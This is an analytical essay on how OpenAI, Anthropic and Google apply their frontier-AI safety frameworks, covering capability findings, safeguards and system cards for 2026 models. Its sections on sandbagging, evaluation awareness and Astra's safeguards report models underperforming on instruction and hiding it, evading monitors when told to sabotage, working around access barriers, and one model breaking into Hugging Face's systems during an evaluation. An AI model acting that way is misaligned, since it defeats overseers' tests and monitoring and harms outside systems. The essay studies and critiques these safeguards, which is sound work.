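OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below High on AI research in July and GPT-6 Astra below High in September, but it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November.

For the September finding, OpenAI relied on five tests, which ranged from optimising low-level code for its own chips to training small language models. The most realistic used 41 bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 percent, or 32 bugs, which was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the indicative threshold.

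This is weak evidence that Astra was below High. With 41 bugs, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, and Astra needed to solve at most nine more to reach the threshold. A model rated High helps as much as an excellent mid-career engineer would, and an engineer who could fix four out of five bugs of this kind would be a very good assistant. OpenAI's better argument is that the tests leave out much of the job. It notes, for example, that tuning a small training run does not show that a model can design and operate one at the frontier. But a model could be an excellent assistant without being able to design and operate a frontier training run.

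The finding for GPT-6.2 Astra, eleven weeks later, therefore isn't very surprising. In the newer card, OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess High from others it calls "informational". This is useful because a company with many results can otherwise choose afterwards which to emphasise.

In February, Anthropic struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level research. It has since replaced that threshold with much more demanding ones, and its findings against these have been more confident. In June, it wrote that Mythos 5 was "well below" its human engineers and improving along the expected trend, and that outside testing by METR was consistent with this. It later found that Claude Opus 5 was "not close" to replacing its researchers and had not caused dramatic acceleration. These findings may well be right, but they don't establish whether the models can automate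 entry-level research.

In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz accepted the company's other findings on the model but rejected this one in a section headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here". His main evidence was a METR report from a few days earlier, which estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

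Whether that contradicts Anthropic depends on what METR's factor measures. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall pace of progress. In its illustrative example, better algorithms and more computing power each contribute half of normal progress. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, and METR's factor measures that speedup, a factor of 1.9 gives an overall pace of (1 + 1.9) / 2 = 1.45 times normal, well short of a doubling. A factor of 3 gives (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, exactly a doubling. If METR's factor already describes the overall pace, 1.9 is just short of the threshold and 3 is far past it.

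On either reading, METR's central estimate is below the threshold and the top of its range reaches it. The threshold also requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest earlier pace and that further acceleration seem likely, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. "Not crossed" is therefore a defensible best guess. But a model crosses the threshold if it "plausibly" accounts for a doubling, so the central estimate should not have to reach it. Mowshowitz's complaint is partly justified on that point, and "cannot be ruled out" would have described the evidence better.

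The two companies' November findings don't conflict with each other, because OpenAI's High is much easier to reach than either of Anthropic's thresholds.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel biological weapons

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, covers models that can substitute for a world-leading specialist. The company has found that none of its recent models crosses it, but in June it called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It also said that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

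Mythos 5 might therefore have met the looser condition for help that Anthropic had dropped a month earlier, though the old wording also required the harm to be greater.

For Mythos 5.2, part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people with relevant expertise had 16 hours to complete a difficult project with the model's help. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from Anthropic's card:

- Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5.
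- Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it.
- No report, from this exercise or earlier ones, has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model had "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small changes.

Together, these results support Anthropic's conclusion. The time savings are large and growing, but CB-2 is about replacing rare expertise, and a specialist must be able to tell a new idea from a minor variation. However, the teams had significant problems with the software around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model itself. An attacker with better software might have got more out of the model.

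Mowshowitz, who agreed with the verdict, wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's decision. This is a fair request, since Halden wrote down its 50 percent threshold before testing H4, and OpenAI publishes rough indicative thresholds for its biology tests. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 sounds low, but readers can't tell whether a 5 would have been enough to change the verdict.

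His doubt that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance is also reasonable. Scores have risen a little with each model, but if poor judgement is what holds the models back, fixing that one weakness could make them much more capable all at once. Someone might even fix it after a model's release, when Anthropic's tests are over, by using better software or dividing up the work better.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, reached a related conclusion, that most of Anthropic's case rested on the model's failures in red teaming with experts and non-experts. In those exercises, the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Exercises with people are more realistic than automated tests, but they are slow,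 small and sensitive to who takes part. They are also hard to repeat every time a company releases a model or someone finds a better way to use one.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes, as a partial remedy, keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. It points out that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons to Mythos 5 even though it found CB-2 not crossed, so important decisions already depend on something other than the threshold. With warning levels, a company could respond when a model became good at, for example, judging whether a design was feasible, without having to decide whether the model had replaced a specialist. This wouldn't prevent a sudden jump, but the company would know which missing skill to watch.

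Outside testing gives some reassurance that no such jump happened at OpenAI in the same month. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the nonprofit SecureBio, found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, and no distinct step change.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

All of these "not crossed" findings assume that the model performed as well as it could. Sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability, could therefore undermine the September finding on AI research or Anthropic's finding on novel weapons. It casts no doubt on Astra's Critical rating for cyber, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser.

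OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by telling it to do so on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol could also sandbag, but Astra was much better at concealing it when told to. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether it is inclined to sandbag on its own.

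A drop of that size could easily change a verdict. If H4 had lost 16 points on Halden's virology test, it would have scored 42 percent instead of 58, and Halden would have recorded it as safely below the warning level of 50. Suspecting sandbagging makes a failed test weaker evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability, even if the model is not sandbagging. In the calculation at the start of this section, Halden's staff assumed that a capable model would fail only 5 percent of the time. If they thought that sandbagging raised this to 30 percent, a fail would reduce the probability of the dangerous ability from 30 percent to only 24 percent, rather than to 5 percent.

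Companies have some ways to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. A score well below chance is suspicious, because a model usually has to know the right answers to avoid them so consistently. Astra's zero on the retired protein test fits this pattern, although a more innocent explanation is likely. Everyday use is a better check where it exists. A model hiding its talent for AI research would also have to be unhelpful in its daily work for the company's staff, who would otherwise probably notice that it did worse on tests than at work. Biology has no equivalent check, because nobody uses a model for weapons work as part of ordinary business. A model could fake the weaknesses Anthropic found in Mythos 5.2, but earlier models had them too, so deliberate underperformance is an unlikely explanation.

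Most sandbagging requires evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness also matters apart from sandbagging for the misalignment thresholds, which concern how a model behaves. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6 percent. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

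OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, which should look less like a test. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and the older model received 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned an evaluation, Astra's advantage remained about the same. This is a good check, but it can only remove cases in which a model stated its suspicion. The critical commentary *GPT-6 Astra* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign.

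Awareness of being tested can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cyber challenges that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the whole setting might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. The result would be much less alarming if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real. But the institute noted that in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before doing things they were not allowed to do.

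Astra mentioned being evaluated more often than the older models did, both in Apollo's tests and in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks. If that trend continues, good behaviour in tests will become weaker evidence that a model has not crossed thresholds such as Google's level for stealth.

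## Required safeguards and the decision to release

After a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, or decides to treat it as crossed, it has to add safeguards and judge whether they are good enough. The safeguards are meant to keep users from misusing the model, thieves from copying its weights, and the model itself from doing serious harm that nobody asked for. The frameworks require these protections at different points.

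| Protection | OpenAI's PF | Google's FSF | Anthropic's own plan in the RSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against misuse | At High for biology or cyber, before external release | At any misuse TCL or CCL, before external release | ASL-3 safeguards for known weapons, extended to more uses for novel ones |
| Against theft of weights | A list of security practices at High | A recommended security level for each CCL | ASL-3 security, plus research on stronger defences once AI can automate research |
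| Against misaligned action | At High for cyber, before large-scale internal use | At the stealth TCL and the AI research CCLs | An account of the risk in each Risk Report |
| During internal use or development | At Critical, in every category | For high-risk internal use, in the AI research and misalignment domain only | An account of the risk in Risk Reports, plus central logs of AI development once AI can automate research |

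### Stopping misuse

OpenAI can argue in three ways that a model is safe from misuse. The model may reliably refuse harmful requests, even when users try jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Monitoring may catch malicious users before they do too much harm. Or OpenAI may give access only to people it has good reason to trust. One of these can be enough for a given route to harm, though in practice OpenAI combines them. For each safeguard, staff choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach, but the framework doesn't give the levels.

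Before 2025, OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by running the dangerous-capability tests again with the safeguards switched on. It now calls that approach "flawed". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a dangerous question, so a low score is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get.

Google builds safeguards and tests them in repeated rounds, then assesses the residual risk and, at a CCL, adds the required safety case.

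Anthropic's main protection is ASL-3, which it first activated in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help novices make weapons, though it had not established that it could. ASL-3 had one standard for misuse and another for theft. Products open to the public had to withstand intensive red teaming, while access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use and trusted customers. The best-known safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers.

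Anthropic narrowed the theft standard eight days before it launched Opus 4. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger from known weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on almost any question than through theft. This argument is reasonable for novices, but a stolen model can also reach large numbers of people if the thief publishes it.

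The current RSP treats ASL-3 protections as a minimum. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, exemptions only for trusted users, continued red teaming, bug bounties (rewards for people who report jailbreaks) and security controls. It can change the details as long as the protections don't get weaker. If a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic will apply protections at least this strong to a wider range of requests.

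### Protecting the weights

In 2024, the American research organisation RAND defined five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a developer's defences should usually stop.

| RAND level | Attackers | Where the three frameworks call for it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Nowhere |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Google's CCLs for CBRN weapons, cyber and manipulation, with extra measures ("2+") |
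| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Google's CCL for accelerating AI research |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking agencies | Google's CCL for automating AI research; Anthropic's industry recommendations for novel weapons and automated research |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Nowhere |

Google adopts RAND's goals but not its specific measures. Google's own level, 2+, adds protections against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks, simulated attacks by skilled adversaries and a 24-hour response team.

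Google chose security level 2+ for CBRN weapons partly because the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. This doesn't account for a more capable thief selling or publishing the weights. For cyber, Google accepts that states might want the model but expects automated defences to limit the damage, and it thinks stricter security would slow innovation too much. GPT-6 Astra makes Google's position on cyber harder to defend, because a state that stole a model like it could start looking for software flaws immediately, without the developer's safeguards, while defenders would still have to find and fix the same flaws.

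These levels are also only recommendations. Google can accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, and it argues that strict security has little benefit unless the whole field adopts it.

OpenAI's framework lists practices such as layered defences, strict limits on staff access, approval of critical changes by several people, and independent audits, rather than using RAND's levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that nobody can judge a company's security from principles like these, and asks OpenAI to state which attackers it expects to stop. RAND's levels specify the attackers, but outsiders would still need an audit to know whether a company had reached a given level.

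### Misaligned action and internal use

OpenAI lists five arguments that a model will not cause severe harm through misalignment. The model may be unable to act on its own, may have good values, or may reliably follow instructions that rule out the harm. Oversight may also catch a harmful action in time, or the system around the model may make such an action impossible. As with misuse, one argument can be enough for each route to harm.

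The arguments about values and instructions depend heavily on the model's behavior in tests and everyday use. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing. Astra's frequent remarks about being evaluated make this more worrying and are a good reason to rely more on oversight and system design, which can work even if the model's values are bad.

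OpenAI requires only security controls for models rated High in AI self-improvement, so GPT-6.2 Astra's November rating in that category added no requirements beyond those that already applied because of its cyber rating.

Once a model reaches Google's threshold for stealth, Google requires regular assessments of misalignment risk in public uses and high-risk internal ones. It will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if it finds the internal risk unacceptable. It does not require extra safeguards against misuse by its own staff, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient. Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for companies that can automate AI research. They should be able to show that even employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe.

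### Anthropic's plan and its advice to the industry

That recommendation describes what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. The RSP separates such recommendations from Anthropic's own commitments, which apply whatever its rivals do.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends that every developer be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Use or theft of the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
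| Novel weapons | Apply ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same for well-resourced teams, probably with security around SL4 |
| Misaligned systems | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | The models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe irreversibly more likely |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Neither state-backed users, thieves, insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

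Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations for known weapons and misaligned systems but does not guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons. For these, it recommends security that could stop most state operations, but it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whose security standard does not require protection against sophisticated insiders. For automated research, Anthropic says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

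Anthropic separated the two because the total danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The split also makes the policy more honest, since readers can see which measures Anthropic thinks are necessary but will not promise. But it means Anthropic could follow its policy fully and still fall short of what it believes safety requires.

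### How much risk is acceptable

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, considers what the model can do, how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and what risk other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower access. The framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the standard "doesn't really say anything", because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right goal at any level of capability.

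Google's criteria are more detailed but don't include a figure either. It considers how effective the safeguards are, how widely it will release the model, what similar public models can do and how often people have tried to misuse such models. It aims for measures in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". If Google finds that a model has reached no threshold, it accepts the risk without further argument.

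In each Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, both for each threat and overall, and it asks whether its models' benefits justify that risk. The company also promises to acknowledge a significant risk even when other developers' models make its own contribution look small.

Suppose that without safeguards, Halden's model H4 would add a 1 percent chance per year of an attack that kills 5,000 people, or 50 expected deaths a year. If safeguards prevent 98 percent of such attacks, one expected death a year remains. OpenAI's framework has no rule for deciding whether that risk is sufficiently minimised. Under Google's criteria, Halden could more easily accept the risk if a rival's unguarded model already offered the same help, because most attackers would use that one. Under Anthropic's criteria, Halden would have to acknowledge the full risk and argue that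 H4's benefits, perhaps in medicine, outweighed it.

Weighing benefits is sensible, because a company that ignored them could never justify releasing anything dangerous. But in principle, large enough benefits could also justify leaving H4 without safeguards, despite its 50 expected deaths. Anthropic has separately promised to maintain ASL-3, which prevents this for known weapons.

### Who decides

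| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who makes the decision | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | A board committee oversees decisions, and the board can reverse them |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with feedback from other staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the decision; must approve it if marginal risk plays a major role |
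| Google | Not named | "The appropriate governance function" | Not described |

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* therefore advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants. The group can still make problems harder to ignore, because OpenAI documents its reasoning and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation.

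At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must also get approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when they justify going ahead largely on the basis of marginal risk, the risk one developer's model adds to that already posed by others. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. This check is useful because executives under commercial pressure can easily accept the argument that others are doing it too.

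Google describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate disagreements, but it doesn't name a committee or an officer, so outsiders could not tell from the framework who had approved a release.

### Astra's safeguards

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's rules for Critical capability, and it came soon after a serious accident. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, so the monitoring did not cover every test in which a model could use tools.

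OpenAI then had to guard against attackers using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions on its own. The company started with the model's refusals. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's improvement is probably real, but the comparison overstates it. OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models that it had told to break earlier GPT models, so Sol was likely to score low. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the result more credible.

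A refusal rate of 91.5 percent would also be poor protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.915^5, or about 36 percent. For Sol, the attacker's chance would be 93 percent. OpenAI therefore adds other layers of protection. Classifiers track the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another system checks it, and a separate monitor blocks high-risk responses that the model fails to refuse. OpenAI can also ban accounts that look risky or make Astra refuse more of their requests.

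Only a limited group can use the most capable version of Astra. OpenAI began with a small number of testers and planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. In a test of writing working demonstrations of attacks, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks under ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether OpenAI trusts the right people and whether criminals can take over their accounts. OpenAI requires individual members to use stronger account security. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests in a broader test of arbitrary cyber tasks.

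OpenAI relies mainly on Astra's training to prevent misaligned action. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or stop its work.

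That second layer works alongside the model instead of checking each action beforehand, so some harm could occur before it intervenes. In some uses of OpenAI's programming interface, it can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning in innocent-looking text, which suggests it could evade monitoring mainly on simpler tasks.

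The Safety Advisory Group gave its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The argument that the safeguards limit the risk of misuse seems stronger than the argument that they limit the risk of misalignment, because OpenAI can measure how often known attacks succeed, whereas Astra may behave better when it detects signs of a test.

### The pauses in training

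Inside the company, OpenAI's measures were more disruptive. Reinforcement learning (RL), in the table below, is training that rewards a model for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and paused RL training of its latest models intended for release for two weeks |
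| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and began monitoring all Astra work that used tools |
| 18 August | Was still holding back its largest planned RL run and many Astra workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra was Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

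OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra, isolated risky work from the internet and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Its new monitoring system starts with detectors that check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they should pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

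Astra took 12 hours to break into an operating system, but a model that already had access could copy a lot of data in an hour. OpenAI has since tightened its rules. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitors detect that a model has got online. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to, though detecting the problem may take longer.

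### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

For a model with Critical cyber capability, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests in August, and on 28 August it restarted a large run for future versions of Astra, so it did not halt development in the ordinary sense. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, not to a finding that Astra was Critical. OpenAI released Astra without first publishing its planned rewrite of the framework.

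On a more favourable reading, OpenAI had met the condition by the time the duty to halt began. It declared Astra Critical only on 1 September, and that day it also described what safeguards for such a model must achieve. They must robustly prevent attackers from using the model against well-protected systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The framework requires OpenAI to specify a standard but does not require the standard to appear in the framework.

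But if the duty begins only with a formal finding, a company can postpone it by postponing the finding. OpenAI had already imposed stricter rules on 7 August because it took the possibility of Critical capability seriously. The standard it described is also too general for outsiders to use to check whether a particular safeguard was strong enough.

OpenAI's practical argument for continuing is better. OpenAI said smaller runs would let it study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before scaling up. It also gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving research into more secure environments. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a form of development, so a complete halt could prevent a company from building the safeguards it needs. This argument is weaker for the large run, which OpenAI needed more for its next models than for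 making Astra safe.

OpenAI therefore followed the purpose of its promise more closely than the wording. It accepted real delays and costs, and restarted the large run only after adding new protections. But it did not stop all development while it worked out the standard, and it did not explain in either of its main posts about the pauses how its actions fit the instruction to halt. A better rule would have allowed work on safeguards and banned training meant to increase capability.

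### What a company may do when its rivals are less careful

The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

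When OpenAI released Astra, it argued that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and did not cite this clause. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions, so rivals' behaviour could influence a release without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered its requirements. Google's criteria also allow such comparisons and do not require Google to announce them.

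Anthropic's clauses describe when the company will be more careful because of its rivals' position:

| Scenario | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
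| All competitors with highly capable models, now or soon, can strongly argue that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic has not found that any of its models has crossed it, so the promises to delay will have little effect until it has such a model or will soon have one. The promises also don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

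The best argument for taking rivals into account is that a company that stops alone may not make anyone safer. If an unguarded model already gives attackers all the help they want, a second company's strict safeguards prevent few attacks, and its customers may move to the less careful company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supports OpenAI's clause partly because the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, though the paper doubts that OpenAI would keep them stronger than a rival's.

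The main argument against judging each model by the risk it adds is that small additions can become a large total. Suppose five companies each release a model whose safeguards independently fail against a certain attacker 10 percent of the time. An attacker who tries all five succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. With only four of the models, the probability would be 34 percent. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds only about seven percentage points, but the five together make the attacker about four times as likely to succeed as one model would.

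A company also has a commercial interest in believing that its rivals are careless, and it usually can't inspect their safeguards. OpenAI's conditions help because they make the company's claim public, so a rival or a journalist can challenge it. Anthropic's requirement for approval by its board and trust adds a check before the decision. A stronger rule would require both whenever a comparison with rivals changes the decision.

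### Releasing the weights

Most of these safeguards depend on the company keeping the weights on its own computers. If it publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the company's classifiers, monitoring or account bans. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats misuse as less worrying when a company can withdraw a model after seeing people abuse it, but nobody can recall weights already downloaded.

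OpenAI's three arguments against misuse rely on robustness, monitoring and trusted access. An open release rules out the last two, so OpenAI would have to show that the model's robustness survives further training by an attacker. Removing dangerous material from the training data might help, since a model cannot easily provide information it never learned, but attackers could try to train it back in. OpenAI would find it very hard to show that an open model with High biological capability met its standard, unless it could argue that similar models were already available.

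Google makes an explicit exception that lets it accept less security for the weights if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. Open models benefit researchers, who can study them closely, and users, who don't have to depend on one company. Google still has a separate duty to reduce the risk of an external release to an acceptable level, but it can count the weak safeguards on other public models in its favour when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

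The RSP contains no such exception. Publishing the weights of a model that had crossed the threshold for known weapons would give everyone access that would otherwise require theft. A developer following Anthropic's recommendations would therefore need strong evidence that the model stayed safe even after users tried to retrain it.

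## Writing and reading a system card

For most outsiders, the system card is the only detailed account of a company's tests and of its reasons for releasing a model. Current cards are long, and much of their content has little to do with the company's safety framework.

### The parts of a card

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is a web page of about 250,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. The table follows the card's order.

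| Part | Contents | Does it answer to the Preparedness Framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Dated corrections and additions | Only where it corrects a part that does |
| Safety overview | Seven main conclusions | Partly |
| Data and training | A few paragraphs on sources and methods | No |
| Internal deployment | Controls on Astra inside OpenAI | Yes, because Critical requires safeguards during development |
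| Model safety | Harmful requests, users under 18, images | No |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks, and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Partly, as evidence about safeguards |
| Health and hallucinations | Quality of medical answers, factual errors | No |
| Alignment | Whether Astra respects restrictions and is honest about its work | Partly, as evidence about misaligned action |
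| Monitorability | Whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning and actions | Partly, for the same reason |
| Preparedness and safeguards | Dangerous capabilities, thresholds and protections | Yes |
| Appendices | Related products and updated tests | It varies |

The scores in the sections on everyday safety are mainly useful for comparing Astra with the other models in the same table. OpenAI built its main test of harmful requests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a failure rate of 10 percent would not mean that one ordinary conversation in ten goes wrong. It also ran the test without the filters and monitors used in its products.

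The alignment and monitorability sections matter to the framework because OpenAI relies mainly on Astra's alignment to prevent harmful actions by the model itself. In one test where the model meets a barrier partway through a task, such as an "access denied" message, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. But Astra is also harder to monitor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and could leave out evidence of harmful actions. OpenAI told both models to write their reasoning in particular ways, for example without certain words. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent.

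OpenAI deserves credit for putting this decline in the overview, where busy readers will see it. It also promises in the card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't say what the limit is, so outsiders couldn't tell if a later model had exceeded it. Anyone tracking a company's commitments has to read its cards as well as its framework.

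Much of the work of writing a system card is giving each result enough context. If Halden's staff reported only that H4 scored 58 percent on a virology test, readers would still need the virologists' average score, the warning level Halden had set beforehand and the test conditions. All of this fits in two or three sentences.

### How Anthropic's and Google's cards differ

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, is 210 pages long. The previous version's card was 319 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*.

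Only about 31 of the 210 pages deal directly with the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Another 49 pages cover alignment, and 40 cover results in areas such as coding, science and office work. The model's possible welfare, which has no section in the main body of the Astra card, gets 27 pages. The 14 pages on cyberattacks are outside the RSP section because the RSP has no cyber threshold.

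A reader who only wants to check the claims about severe risks could start with the executive summary and the sections on the RSP and cyberattack. The parts of the alignment section on how reliable the assessment is and how well the model can evade safeguards are also useful. Together these come to about 60 pages.

Anthropic also includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment. The review might catch mistakes or omissions, but it is weak evidence that the conclusions are right, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve a flattering assessment.

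Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops". Length is at best a rough guide to how much a card reveals about safety, because forty pages of product benchmarks help customers choose a model but do little to show whether it has crossed a threshold for biological weapons.

The next table compares the Astra card with two newer Anthropic cards. The release dates come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

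| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model released | 3 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Card published | Same day | Same day | By 11 November |
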